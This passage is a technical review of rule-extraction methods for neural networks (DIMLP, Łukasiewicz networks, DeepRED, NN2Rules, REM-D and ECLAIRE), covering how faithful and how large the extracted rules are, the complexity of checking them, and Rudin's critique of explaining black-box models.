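*Characterization of Symbolic Rules Embedded in Deep DIMLP Networks* (Bologna and Hayashi, 2017) describes the discretized interpretable multilayer perceptron (DIMLP). Each neuron in its first hidden layer receives only one of the network's inputs and has a staircase activation function instead of a smooth one. The layers above are ordinary dense layers with sigmoid neurons.

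The simplest staircase activation function has a single step. A neuron with weight w outputs 1 if w × x + bias > 0 and 0 otherwise, so it switches at exactly x = −bias / w. The usual version uses 50 steps to approximate the sigmoid for values of w × x + bias between −5 and 5. With a weight of 10 and a bias of −5, that range corresponds to x between 0 and 1, and the neuron's output changes every 0.02. The output is therefore the same for x = 0.313 and x = 0.317, which fall on the same step.

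The dense layers therefore receive only the step that each input is on. However complicated their calculations, the network's answer can change only at one of these known thresholds, so every class boundary runs parallel to an axis. Like rules, this network cannot represent a slanted boundary such as Zilke's x₁ ≥ x₂.

An exact description of the whole network is still impractical, because 50 steps on each of nine inputs divide the space into about 2 × 10¹⁵ boxes. Bologna and Hayashi's algorithm uses the training examples to decide which thresholds matter:

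1. For each threshold, count the training examples for which crossing it would change the network's answer.
2. Grow a decision tree that always splits on the threshold with the highest count.
3. Turn the tree into rules and drop terms, as long as the rules still give the network's answer on every training example. Drop the terms whose removal makes a rule cover the most additional examples first.
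4. Delete unnecessary rules, then shift the remaining thresholds so that each rule covers as many examples as possible.

The rules match the network on 100% of the training examples by construction. On new examples, the match is only approximate:

| Task | Network accuracy | Rule accuracy | Fidelity | Number of rules | Terms per rule | Examples without a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid disease (3 networks) | 99.2% | 99.5% | 99.6% | 5 | 3.8 | under 1% |
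| Breast cancer (25 networks) | 97.1% | 96.5% | 98.8% | 12.5 | 2.7 | under 1% |
| Digit 5 or 8, deep network | 99.5% | 96.1% | 96.4% | 879 | 7.7 | 3.4% |
| Digit 0 or other, deep network | 99.4% | 96.7% | 97.1% | 832 | 7.3 | 14.1% |
| Same, with 1,500 training examples | 97.9% | 96.1% | 96.8% | 54 | 4.7 | 7.3% |

For the two medical tasks, Bologna and Hayashi combined several networks into an ensemble. A smaller rule set for the thyroid task has just two rules and a default:

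- IF NOT x₃ AND NOT x₈ AND x₁₇ > 0.0061 AND x₁₉ < 0.1510 AND x₂₁ > 0.0648 THEN class 2
- IF x₁₇ > 0.0061 AND x₂₁ < 0.0645 THEN class 3
- ELSE class 1 (normal)

It is right on 99.4% of the test cases, while calling every patient normal would be right on about 93%.

The digit results are less favorable than they first look, because the fidelity figures seem to count it as agreement when no rule applies and the network itself supplies the answer. For digit 0, Bologna and Hayashi compare their smallest rule set with DeepRED, which reached a fidelity of 87% to 89.5% with about 200 terms. Their rules have 254 terms and a reported fidelity of 96.8%, but the rules alone reproduce the network's answer for about 90% of examples. DeepRED has a default rule for examples that no other rule covers. With such a default, the DIMLP rules would have a fidelity between 90% and 97%.

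The network loses little accuracy under this restriction. On all ten digits, a deep DIMLP averaged 98.6%, compared with 98.4% for the best ordinary network of this type that Bologna and Hayashi cite. But the deep DIMLP had about three million weights, too many for them to extract rules in a reasonable time, so they used three smaller networks with 121 inputs instead.

A DIMLP also does not simplify neurons that combine many inputs. Yes/no inputs already have only two values, and everything above the first hidden layer is an ordinary dense network. The rules come from one tree grown on the training examples, without descriptions of the hidden layers, so the design does not help with parity.

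### Networks whose neurons are formulas

In Łukasiewicz networks, the restriction applies to every neuron. They are based on Łukasiewicz logic, in which a statement can have any degree of truth from 0 (false) to 1 (true):

- NOT x = 1 − x
- x AND y = max(0, x + y − 1)
- x OR y = min(1, x + y)

When truth values are only 0 or 1, these are the ordinary logical operations. For values in between, AND is stricter and OR more generous than everyday usage suggests. Two half-true statements are completely false when joined by AND and completely true when joined by OR.

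The formulas look like neurons because each is a sum cut off at 0 or 1. A neuron that limits its sum to this range, with weights of −1, 0 or 1, is exactly one of these operations if its bias has the right value. Leandro (2026), in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, gives the condition. If p inputs have weight 1 and n inputs have weight −1, then:

- a bias of 1 − p makes the neuron an AND of all the inputs, with NOT before those whose weight is −1;
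- a bias of n makes it an OR of the same terms.

A neuron with weights of 1, 1 and −1 for x₁, x₂ and x₃ computes x₁ AND x₂ AND NOT x₃ if its bias is −1, and x₁ OR x₂ OR NOT x₃ if its bias is 1. With a bias of 0 it fits neither form, and for yes/no inputs it is the M-of-N rule 2-of-{x₁, x₂, NOT x₃}. Leandro's procedure approximates neurons that fit neither form by trying trees of two-input neurons and keeping the one whose output is closest on average. If every neuron computes an AND or an OR of this kind, the network can be read as a formula without approximation.

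Ordinary training produces weights like 0.37, so Leandro compares three ways of driving them to whole numbers, which he calls crystallization:

- Levenberg–Marquardt training (LM) finds good weights quickly on small problems, but they may not end up near whole numbers.
- Straight-through estimation rounds the weights to −1, 0 or 1 whenever the network computes an answer, while training adjusts an unrounded copy.
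- The proximal method adds two penalties to the error. One grows with the size of the weights. The other, the sum of w²(1 − w²), is zero only when every weight is −1, 0 or 1. It does for weights roughly what polarisation does for activations.

Leandro combines LM with skip connections, which pass a layer's input on to its output. A merge neuron adds the two signals, each with a weight of 1, so it is an AND if its bias is −1 and an OR if its bias is 0. Any other whole-number bias would make its output constant. These neurons therefore satisfy the condition even if the layer between them doesn't. On the heart-disease task, adding skip connections raised the number of LM trials that ended with whole-number weights from zero to nine out of ten.

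Leandro tested the methods on six small public data sets, with ten trials each. The MONK tasks are artificial problems about the features of robots:

| Task | LM with skip connections | Straight-through | Proximal | LM trials that crystallized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 66.8% | 66.5% | 66.0% | 6 of 10 |
| Heart disease | 57.0% | 60.7% | 60.0% | 9 of 10 |
| MONK-1 | 56.5% | 60.0% | 55.8% | 7 of 10 |
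| MONK-2 | 63.1% | 70.4% | 67.1% | 7 of 10 |
| MONK-3 | 71.4% | 63.2% | 47.2% | 10 of 10 |
| Breast cancer | 63.2% | 57.2% | 63.2% | 0 of 10 |

These mean accuracies are poor. On every task except MONK-1, the proximal method ended with the same constant answer in all ten trials, so its column shows roughly what a network can score without using the inputs. The other methods rarely do much better. For example, 37 of the 61 patients in the heart-disease test set are healthy, so calling everyone healthy would score 60.7%, the same as the best mean in the table. The restriction appears to reduce accuracy a lot, but the paper doesn't show by how much because Leandro doesn't report how ordinary networks perform on the same data.

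Leandro identifies only one result as a fully exact formula. In one MONK-3 trial, LM found NOT (body_shape OR jacket_colour) after six iterations, with an accuracy of 97.2%. An incomplete formula is a more likely cause of the remaining errors than noise in the data, which is Leandro's explanation. The MONK-3 class consists of robots that are neither octagonal nor wearing a blue jacket, plus those with a green jacket and a sword. The formula matches only the first part. The second part adds 12 of the 432 test cases, which equals the missing 2.8%.

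Leandro also presents a heart-disease formula that uses 5 of the 22 inputs and is 85% accurate. It came from a trial of the proximal method, but he reports that the method scored 60.0% in all ten trials on this task, so the formula can't have come from any of those ten. The formula alone is weak evidence that the method finds good medical rules.

### Which network do the rules explain?

One objection to retraining is that the rules describe the new network, not the one that needed explaining. The internal logic can change a great deal even if the two networks give nearly the same answers. In González and colleagues' experiment, the original networks were perfect and the retrained ones could lose at most 1% in accuracy, so they disagreed on no more than 1% of the cases. But in the example with two situations, neuron h(1,6) of the original network represented the whole second situation, while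 after retraining three neurons together represented it. Someone who wanted to know which hidden features the original network had formed would get the wrong answer from the retrained one.

In her evaluation, González compared the rules with the original functions, because comparing them with the altered networks would have given the pruned versions an unfair advantage. She saw too little evidence to assume that imitating the altered network is always preferable.

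The usual response is to replace the old network with the new one, so that the rules describe the network that makes the decisions. This can reduce accuracy by up to 1%. It works for a hospital or bank that trains its own network, but not for an auditor who has to examine a network already in use, or an investigator who wants to know why the old network made a particular mistake last year.

Replacing the network doesn't make the rules exact either. González warns that the rules may omit features because they hardly affect the network's accuracy, even though those features lead to an undesirable answer in some case. This also applies to a pruned network, and to a DIMLP on any example outside the training data. Leandro responds that in a fully crystallized network the formula is the model, so it leaves nothing out. The formula can then be used on its own to make decisions, and the network is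 needed only to find it.

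## How faithfully do extracted rules match the network?

DeepRED's rules can match the hand-built XOR network on every input, but they were less faithful to the networks Zilke trained in the usual way. On artif-I, the data set designed to be hard for decision trees, DeepRED reached about 93% fidelity with 12 terms. A comparable run of the baseline, C4.5 trained directly on the network's outputs, reached about 92% with 265 terms. On artif-II, the easier data set, DeepRED's fidelity was about the same as on artif-I, but the baseline's rules were shorter and much more accurate.

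DeepRED did worst on the handwritten digits:

| Method | Terms | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| DeepRED | 1 | 87% |
| DeepRED | 120,426 | 94% |
| C4.5 baseline | 8 | about 94% |
| C4.5 baseline | 271 | about 96% |

The network had to tell zeros from other digits. (Zilke and colleagues call the task "1 vs. rest", but class 1 contains everything except zeros, according to a footnote in the thesis.) One pixel is enough for 87%, perhaps one near the center, which a zero leaves blank. DeepRED needed more than 120,000 terms to gain another seven percentage points, while the baseline needed eight terms. Only 4 of the 21 runs on this network finished, so other settings might have done better. One of the failed runs produced 275,104 rules, but 24 hours weren't enough to measure their fidelity.

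Zilke sees one sign that the rules follow the network and not just the data. On the letter data, the rules agreed with the network about 3 percentage points more often than with the true classes. The network was wrong on only 2.7% of the test examples, so the gap could hardly be larger, and the rules must have repeated nearly all of the network's dozen or so mistakes. But some of those examples may look like the wrong class, in which case any short rule set would make the same mistakes.

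### What the artif-I rules contain

Because artif-I has a known definition, it's possible to check what the 93% consists of. An example belongs to class 2 if x₁ = x₂, if x₁ > x₂ and x₃ > 0.4, or if x₃ > x₄ > x₅ and x₂ > 0. Everything else is class 1, which DeepRED described with four rules:

- IF x₁ ≤ 0 AND x₂ > 0 AND x₂ ≤ 0.5 THEN class 1
- IF x₁ ≤ 0.5 AND x₂ > 0.5 THEN class 1
- IF x₁ > 0 AND x₁ ≤ 0.5 AND x₂ ≤ 0.25 AND x₃ ≤ 0.38 THEN class 1
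- IF x₁ > 0 AND x₂ ≤ 0.75 AND x₃ ≤ 0.38 THEN class 1

The input x₁ can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, and x₂ takes values in steps of 0.25, so the first two rules cover exactly the cases with x₁ < x₂. The other two rules apply when x₁ > x₂ and put the threshold for x₃ at 0.38, close to the true 0.4. DeepRED therefore recovered the first two conditions of the definition.

The fourth rule probably contains a misprint. As printed, it covers everything the third rule covers, yet Zilke reports that removing any of the four lowers fidelity by at least 4 percentage points. The printed rule also applies to some examples with x₁ = x₂ = 0.5, which belong to class 2. Both problems disappear if the rule begins with x₁ > 0.5. The four rules are then correct in about 92% of cases when the inputs vary evenly over their ranges, compared with 90% for the printed version.

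DeepRED missed the third condition because input pruning had removed x₄ and x₅, so no rule could include them. The network must have learned most of this condition, because the condition alone decides the class in about 7% of cases and the network is 99.4% accurate. The rules get nearly all of those cases wrong. A reader who trusted the rules would wrongly conclude that x₄ and x₅ don't affect the network's output.

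### How errors accumulate

DeepRED trains each tree on the network's real activations. After merging, however, the rules from the layer below replace those activations, and the tree can't correct errors in those rules.

Suppose that each tree uses two conditions on the layer below, that each condition has its own tree, and that each tree is wrong on 3% of examples even when its conditions are right. Suppose also that the errors are independent. A network with two hidden layers then needs 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 trees. If any error spoiled the final answer, the rules would be right only when all seven trees were, which happens in 0.97⁷ = 81% of cases. But many errors have no effect. If a rule requires two conditions and one is false, it doesn't matter whether the description of the other is right. The last column therefore assumes that a wrong condition changes the result of the tree above it only half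 of the time:

| Hidden layers | Trees | Fidelity if every error counts | Fidelity if half of the errors carry over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 91% | 94% |
| 2 | 7 | 81% | 91% |
| 3 | 15 | 63% | 89% |

Real trees often use more than two conditions. With five conditions per tree and two hidden layers, there would be 31 trees, and the stricter calculation gives 39%. But descriptions of similar neurons tend to be wrong on the same examples, which limits how much their errors add up.

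González and colleagues added a clean-up step to DeepRED partly to contain these errors, so it runs after each tree and between substitutions. In their preliminary tests, CRED's original pruning was too aggressive for deep networks. If an intermediate rule is too general, its effect on the final answer shows only after the last substitution.

### Why more data sometimes made the rules worse

On the artif-II and letter networks, DeepRED's fidelity improved when it used 25% of the training data instead of 10%, but often fell when it used more. The baseline improved more often with additional data. Zilke had expected DeepRED to benefit from more training examples. Zilke and colleagues left the explanation for these results to future research.

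One possible explanation is overfitting between the inputs and the first hidden layer. González and colleagues saw this in dense parity networks, where the rules also got worse with more data. But overfitting is unusually harmful on parity, so it may not explain the results for artif-II and the letters.

A more general reason could be that larger training sets contain more borderline examples. At the most detailed setting, C4.5 keeps splitting to separate them. Each new threshold on a hidden neuron then needs its own tree in the layer below, and each added tree can introduce errors.

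The comparison may also be skewed because it includes only runs that finished. Memory ran out in 13 of 36 runs on artif-II and 10 of 36 on the letter data. If runs that built detailed trees from large training sets failed most often, the remaining runs with a lot of data would mostly have coarser settings. None of these explanations has been tested directly.

### What a fidelity score leaves open

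Fidelity is an average over a sample, so a high score can coexist with large errors on a small group of examples, as in artif-I. The examples that the network gets wrong are often the ones that need explaining most. Lal and Mithal (2022), in *NN2Rules*, measured how well trees imitate networks on these examples. They used a simplified TREPAN that learns from the network's answers on the training data without generating new examples:

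| Data | Fidelity on all test examples | Fidelity where the network was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 94.9% | 85.5% |
| Contraception | 93.6% | 90.4% |
| Nursery admissions | 98.4% | 87.5% |
| Car ratings | 95.1% | 38.5% |

The figure for cars is consistent with agreement on 5 out of 13 errors, so it is imprecise. But in all four data sets, the tree agreed with the network less often on the network's errors. Lal and Mithal point out that such errors come from patterns that the network learned wrongly or that barely appear in the data. A tree that learns from the same data is unlikely to pick up these patterns. If someone used the tree to find out why the network misclassified a car, the tree would usually classify that car correctly.

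Rules that match the network on every test example may still disagree with it on other inputs. If the rules and network agree on all 1,652 test examples of artif-II, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as 0.18% (at 95% confidence). This bound applies only to future examples that come from the same source as the test set.

It isn't clear how closely rules should match the network on inputs outside the data. González and colleagues note that a network's response to implausible inputs may be meaningless, and that reproducing it could make the rules more complicated without improving them on realistic examples. They cite a comparison of TREPAN variants in which the one that generated no new examples did best. Ignoring strange inputs may be reasonable when the rules are meant to explain typical decisions, but not when they are used for a safety check, because a broken sensor can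 produce such inputs.

Two models can also make the same predictions for different reasons. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) distinguishes external fidelity, which compares only the predictions, from internal fidelity, which concerns the decision process. It describes one way to measure internal fidelity, which is to rank the inputs by importance for each model and compare the rankings. According to *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (2022), other researchers compare how much each input contributes to a prediction, for example with SHAP, which divides a prediction among the inputs. These measures can reveal that two models rely on different inputs, but models can give an input the same importance and still use it differently.

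DeepRED extracts rules from individual neurons, but these rules can still match a neuron's output without describing how the neuron computes it. In the XOR network, C4.5 could describe the XOR neuron with two thresholds on h₁ and ignore h₂, although the neuron adds up both. The rules would still be right on every input. El Mekkaoui and colleagues therefore count decompositional methods as surrogate methods too, meaning that they build simpler models to imitate the original. Here the simpler models imitate the neurons one by one instead of the whole network.

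A surrogate that imitates a network well isn't necessarily a good predictor. In *Faithful to What?* (2025), a linear model closely matched a network's predictions of medical insurance costs (0.92 on the paper's measure) but did worse on the actual costs.

### Rules that agree with the network on every input

NN2Rules, which Lal and Mithal developed at LinkedIn, derives rules from the network's weights without sampling, and the rules give the same class as the network for every possible input. It is mainly intended for ReLU neurons, which replace negative sums with 0. NN2Rules keeps the activation as a formula in terms of the inputs, whereas DeepRED only checks whether the activation is above a threshold.

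Lal and Mithal illustrate this with a network that decides whether a tomato is ripe. A tomato is red or yellow, and small, medium or big. Each of these five values has its own input, which is 1 if the value applies and 0 otherwise:

n₁ = ReLU(4 × red + yellow + small + 2 × medium + 2 × big − 5)

n₂ = ReLU(3 × red + 2 × yellow + 2 × small + 3 × medium + 3 × big − 5)

The network answers "ripe" if n₁ + n₂ − 1 is positive. For a red tomato, the sum in n₁ is 4 + 1 − 5 = 0 if it is small and 4 + 2 − 5 = 1 if it is medium or big. For a yellow one, the sum is always negative, so n₁ is 0. The other neuron has different weights but ends up with the same values:

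| Rule | n₁ | n₂ |
|---|---|---|
| IF red | medium + big | medium + big |
| IF yellow | 0 | 0 |

For red tomatoes, the output neuron therefore receives 2 × (medium + big) − 1, which is positive unless the tomato is small. For yellow ones it receives −1. This gives the final rules:

- IF red AND medium THEN ripe
- IF red AND big THEN ripe
- ELSE not ripe

For larger networks, the procedure has three steps:

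1. For each neuron in the first hidden layer, find the combinations of input values that settle whether its sum is positive, whatever the remaining inputs are. Attach the formula for the sum to the combinations that make it positive, and 0 to the others.
2. For each neuron in the next layer, take one rule from every neuron below it and join them with AND. Wherever the joined rule applies, all the incoming activations have formulas, so the neuron's own sum has one too. Search again for the values that settle whether this sum is positive.
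3. Repeat the second step up to the output neuron, where a positive sum means the first class.

No step involves an approximation, so errors can't accumulate. Joining the rules could take a very long time, because p neurons with n rules each allow up to nᵖ combinations. NN2Rules therefore makes every rule start with the first input feature, continue with the second, and so on. Two rules are then compatible only if one is the beginning of the other, and joining two lists of n rules produces at most 2n rules. However, this ordering splits some rules into several. For example, if only size mattered but color came first, the single rule "IF big" would become "IF red AND big" and "IF yellow AND big".

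The guarantee also requires a network that chooses between two classes and takes only categorical inputs. Lal and Mithal divided each numerical input, such as age, into three ranges before training, so the networks never received the exact values. The exact match applies to ReLU networks, because the method can handle sigmoid hidden neurons only by approximating them as on or off.

The test networks had just nine hidden neurons, six in one layer and three in the next, but some of the rule lists were long:

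| Data | Possible inputs | Rules for an exact match | Rules that apply to a training example | Fidelity of those rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 108,864 | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% |
| Contraception | 18,432 | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% |
| Nursery admissions | 12,960 | 280 | 242 | 98.5% |
| Car ratings | 1,728 | 182 | 163 | 94.5% |

For adult income, the exact list is about seven times as long as a list of the distinct positive training examples. Most of its rules cover combinations that never occur in the training data. Dropping those rules makes the list much shorter, but it is then no longer guaranteed to match the network. On the nursery data, the shortened list agreed with the network on only 53% of the network's errors, a smaller share than for the simplified TREPAN.

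An exact match is also easy to get without NN2Rules at this scale, because a computer can run such a small network on all 108,864 possible inputs and record the outputs. NN2Rules would be more valuable for networks with too many possible inputs to list, but the experiments don't show how it performs on them.

### How hard it is to check a rule

If a method can't guarantee that its rules match the network, someone could try to verify them afterwards. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, studied how hard this is. A rule holds for a network if every input that meets the IF part leads to an output that meets the THEN part. Checking this is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks and for networks that work only with zeros and ones. M-of-N rules are no easier to check.

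A problem belongs to the class co-NP if every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Here the proof is a counterexample, an input for which the rule fails, and anyone who has it can confirm the failure by running the network on it. But finding a counterexample, or making sure that none exists, can be extremely slow. A problem is co-NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in the class, and co-NP-complete if it also belongs to the class. All known methods for such problems can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem, and most computer scientists believe no method can avoid this.

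Some logical formulas, such as (a OR b) AND NOT a AND NOT b, can never be true, but no known method always detects this quickly when a formula has hundreds of variables. Wurm's proof turns any formula of a standard type into a ReLU network that outputs 1 if its inputs make the formula true and less than 1 otherwise. The rule "if all inputs are between 0 and 1, the output is below 1" then holds exactly when the formula can never be true. A fast way to check rules would therefore also solve this old logic problem quickly.

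Checking a rule is hard because the ReLU neurons can have so many on/off patterns. For any one pattern, the network is linear, and a computer can quickly determine whether any input fits the pattern and breaks the rule. The nine hidden neurons in Lal and Mithal's networks allow at most 512 patterns, whereas 200 neurons allow up to about 10⁶⁰. This is a worst-case result, however, and many rules may be easy to check, for instance because their conditions make most patterns impossible.

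Wurm knows of no earlier attempt to verify extracted rules, but Sebastian Thrun's validity interval analysis came close in the 1990s. It starts with a range for each input and for the output, then uses linear programming to narrow these ranges, passing forwards and backwards through the network. If a range becomes empty, no input within the starting ranges can produce an output in the starting output range. A rule is therefore proved if a range becomes empty when the input ranges represent the rule's conditions and the output range represents the opposite answer.

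A rule set can also be tested for consistency and exhaustiveness, neither of which depends on a particular network. A set is consistent if some network could obey all its rules, and exhaustive if the rules leave at most one possible output for every input. Wurm shows that testing for either property is co-NP-hard for ordinary IF-THEN rules with thresholds.

He also proves that no finite set of such rules can fully determine the numerical output of a ReLU network, unless that output is constant. The rules can only confine the output to ranges, so a slightly different network can always satisfy the same rules. NN2Rules shows, however, that rules can determine which class a network chooses.

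### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that in areas such as medicine and criminal justice, researchers should train models that people can understand instead of building surrogates to explain opaque ones. Her central claim is that explanations "must be wrong", because an explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace it. With 90% agreement, one explanation in ten is wrong, so a user can't fully trust either the explanation or the model. The surrogate is also a second model to debug.

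Rudin adds that a surrogate can match a model's predictions while using different features. COMPAS is a commercial system that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to its predictions, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a surrogate can use race to imitate a system that uses only the other two. Rudin thinks COMPAS may well be such a system. She would call surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

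Her alternative depends on readable models being accurate enough. She reports that on data with meaningful features, simple and complex models often perform about equally well. CORELS produced three short rules about age and past crimes that predict repeat arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's power grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1%, and being able to see mistakes in the data helped most.

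Lal and Mithal's results partly support her. A decision tree trained directly on the data was less accurate than the network by 1.1 percentage points for adult income, 1.3 for nursery admissions, 2.8 for cars and 3.7 for contraception. Whether a gap of this size justifies an opaque model depends on how serious a mistake would be. A more careful search for a readable model might also have narrowed the gap.

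*Metafeatures-based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data* (2020) treats imitating the model as the purpose of rule extraction, so it judges rules by fidelity rather than accuracy. Zilke similarly says that DeepRED's rules are for understanding the network, not for classifying new examples. This responds to the criticism that the rules classify poorly, but it does not address the concern that they mislead. Zilke acknowledges that even on artif-I, the rules' fidelity was too low to explain the network properly.

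The 10% of explanations that are wrong are less of a problem than Rudin suggests, because anyone who has both models can run them on the same input and discard the explanation whenever their outputs differ. This doesn't help with the COMPAS problem, where the two models give the same answer for different reasons.

The claim that a perfect explanation makes the original network unnecessary holds for making predictions. But NN2Rules shows that a perfect explanation can still be impossible to understand, because nobody can take in 12,802 rules. Even when perfect rules are readable, the network may have been necessary to find them. The clearest example so far is DeepRED's success with parity, but that network was built by hand, so it is a weak argument for extraction in practice.

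*Interpretable machine learning for genomics* objects that readable models can't adequately handle many interesting real-world problems. It cites an argument by Watson and colleagues that doctors must use whatever technology gives patients the best results on average, even if it is opaque. Rudin accepts that such cases might exist, but says she has never come across one in her own work on high-stakes decisions.

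Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023), in *No silver bullet*, question whether supposedly readable models are self-explanatory. Even Zilke's small example tree has a path with a redundant condition, x₁ ≤ 20. In larger trees, a path can contain any number of such conditions, and people usually can't spot them. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev therefore want a computer to find a set of input values that guarantees the answer but would not if any of them were left out.

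The same redundancy affects rules extracted from a network. For trees and rule lists, however, a computer can usually find the smallest sets of values that guarantee the class quickly. For a ReLU network, even checking that a given set guarantees the class is the kind of check that Wurm found to be co-NP-complete.

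## Why do the rules grow so fast, and what do later methods do about it?

DeepRED's merging step can turn a few hundred short rules into billions of long ones. Suppose a rule for class 1 has four terms, each about a neuron in the last hidden layer, and the tree for each term yields three alternative rules. Substitution has to combine every alternative for one term with every alternative for the others, so the single rule becomes 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 rules. With t terms and r alternatives per term:

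rules after one substitution = rᵗ

If the alternatives have four terms each, all 81 rules now have 16 terms, and the next substitution again finds three alternatives for every term. That turns each of the 81 rules into 3¹⁶, or about 43 million:

| | Rules | Terms per rule |
|---|---|---|
| Before substitution | 1 | 4 |
| After one substitution | 3⁴ = 81 | 16 |
| After two | 3²⁰ ≈ 3.5 billion | 64 |
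| After three | 3⁸⁴ ≈ 10⁴⁰ | 256 |

A network with two hidden layers needs two substitutions. Before merging, it has at most 1 + 12 + 144 = 157 intermediate rules, because each term adds only its own three rules to the list. The count grows to billions when merging writes out the combinations of these rules.

These are upper limits, because DeepRED deletes contradictory combinations after each substitution and the same term often occurs several times in a merged rule. If the 81 rules use only ten different terms about the first hidden layer, each rule has at most ten terms once repeats are removed. The second substitution then yields at most 81 × 3¹⁰ rules, which is still about 4.8 million.

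The total also rises steeply with the size of the trees. Two substitutions with four alternatives per term give about 1.1 trillion rules, 315 times as many as with three. NN2Rules limits this kind of multiplication by making all its rules test the inputs in the same order, but DeepRED's trees have no common order.

### Where the 2016 runs failed

Zilke recorded how each of the 141 DeepRED runs ended:

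| Network | Runs | Finished | Out of memory | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artif-I | 36 | 11 | 24 | 1 |
| Artif-II | 36 | 23 | 13 | 0 |
| Letter | 36 | 26 | 10 | 0 |
| Digits | 21 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| XOR | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 141 | 76 | 54 | 11 |

All 54 memory failures happened during merging, most of them in the first merge. Most runs that exceeded 24 hours did so earlier, while C4.5 was still growing trees on large training sets.

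Runs can fail even on a small network. The artif-I network has only five inputs and 110 weights, but 25 of its 36 runs failed. The hand-built XOR network has the most layers, but its trees yield only one or two short rules per term, and most of the combinations contradict each other.

The failed run on the digits produced 275,104 rules of unknown fidelity. It used only a tenth of the training data (about 1,200 images), no input pruning and the coarsest stopping parameters. That is about 230 rules per training image, so a list of the images with the network's answers would have been far shorter. Zilke suggests that a future version should stop C4.5 from growing large trees when memory problems are foreseeable.

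### What input pruning rescued

On the digit data, DeepRED finished only with input pruning, a step it borrows from RxREN. It finished 4 of the 9 runs in which pruning removed at least one pixel and none of the 12 runs without pruning. Three of those four used the coarsest stopping parameters and one used the middle setting, so no run with the most detailed setting finished. On artif-I, artif-II and the letter data, at least one run finished at every pruning level, including no pruning.

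Pruning can't do much about the most common failure, though. DeepRED merges from the output back towards the inputs, so in a network with two hidden layers the first merge involves only conditions on hidden neurons. Removing inputs affects that step only indirectly, by changing the activations. Pruning helps directly in the second merge, where the trees have fewer inputs to split on.

The loss of fidelity from pruning is clearest on artif-I, where pruning removed x₄ and x₅. Rules on the other three inputs can't recover this loss by guessing when x₃ > x₄ > x₅ holds, because the condition is false at least half of the time for any value of x₃. No such rule set could get much above the 93% fidelity that DeepRED reached, so pruning caused almost all of the missing fidelity. It also reduced the rule set to only 12 terms.

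On the digits, the best pruned run reached 94%, two percentage points below the C4.5 baseline, which could use every pixel. It is unclear how much of that gap is due to pruning, because no run without pruning finished.

### REM-D merges earlier

REM-D, which Zohreh Shams and colleagues published in 2021, makes two changes to DeepRED. It replaces C4.5 with C5.0, which is faster and usually builds better trees, and it merges each set of intermediate rules as soon as it extracts them. DeepRED grows the trees for all layers first, so it has to keep their rules in memory until the end. Merging early can also reduce the number of trees, because once REM-D deletes a contradictory rule, it doesn't need to grow trees for terms that occur only in that rule.

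Neither change removes the multiplication. A rule with four terms and three alternatives for each still becomes 81 rules, no matter when the merging takes place. According to *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, the worst-case running time of both methods grows exponentially with network depth and training set size. Training set size matters because more examples allow larger trees, which supply more alternatives per term.

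### ECLAIRE grows one tree for a whole rule

The same 2021 paper introduces ECLAIRE (Efficient CLAuse-wIse Rule Extraction). It replaces a rule's entire IF part at once, whereas DeepRED and REM-D replace it term by term. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the training examples through the network, and record the activations in every hidden layer and the class that the network predicts.
2. For each hidden layer separately, use C5.0 to predict the network's class from that layer's activations, and turn the tree into rules.
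3. For each of these rules, label every training example true if it meets the whole IF part and false if it doesn't.
4. Use C5.0 again to predict this label from the network's inputs. Keep the rules that conclude "true", and give them the class of the rule they describe.
5. Put the rules from all the hidden layers into one set. To classify an example, take a majority vote among the rules that apply, or use a default class if none does.

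In the CRED example, CRED needed two trees for the rule IF h₂ > 0.5 AND h₁ ≤ 0.6, and then had to combine their rules. ECLAIRE would grow a single tree for both conditions together, so it would not need to combine rules.

The rule counts are therefore added instead of multiplied. If the trees for two hidden-layer rules yield N₁ and N₂ rules on the inputs, the result has N₁ + N₂ rules. A hidden-layer rule with four terms might become three rules instead of 81, although a tree for four conditions at once may well need more leaves than a tree for one.

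This is also why the running time is polynomial. A tree grown on N examples has at most N leaves, so each hidden layer yields at most N rules, and each rule needs one further tree. C5.0 takes time proportional to N² × m, where m is the number of neurons in the widest layer (counting the inputs as a layer). For d hidden layers, the total grows at most in proportion to

d × N³ × m

Doubling the number of layers at most doubles ECLAIRE's computing time, but doubling the number of training examples can multiply it by eight. This bound doesn't guarantee a readable result. By the same reasoning, ECLAIRE could in theory produce up to N² rules per layer, where N is the number of training examples.

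### What ECLAIRE gives up

Each tree in step 4 of ECLAIRE leads directly from the inputs to a condition on a hidden layer, however deep, so ECLAIRE no longer describes each layer by the one before it. As a result, readers can't trace how a concept in the third layer arises from concepts in the second. The rules describe combinations of neurons, so they also don't show what a single neuron responds to unless a hidden-layer rule has only one term.

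This probably makes ECLAIRE unsuitable for parity, the problem that made DeepRED known. In the last hidden layer of the hand-built parity network, C5.0 would easily find that the answer is "odd" when neither neuron is on. But ECLAIRE would then need a single tree to express "neither is on" in terms of the eight inputs. That condition is equivalent to parity, so no first split has any information gain.

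### The 2021 benchmark

The authors tested ECLAIRE on six tasks. All the networks were fully connected and trained in the usual way:

| Task | Examples | Inputs | Neurons in the hidden layers | Network accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR of two inputs among ten | 1,000 | 10 | 64-32-16 | 96.6% |
| Breast cancer, hormone-receptor type | 1,980 | 1,000 | 128-16 | 97.9% |
| Breast cancer, tissue type | 1,695 | 1,004 | 128-16 | 91.2% |
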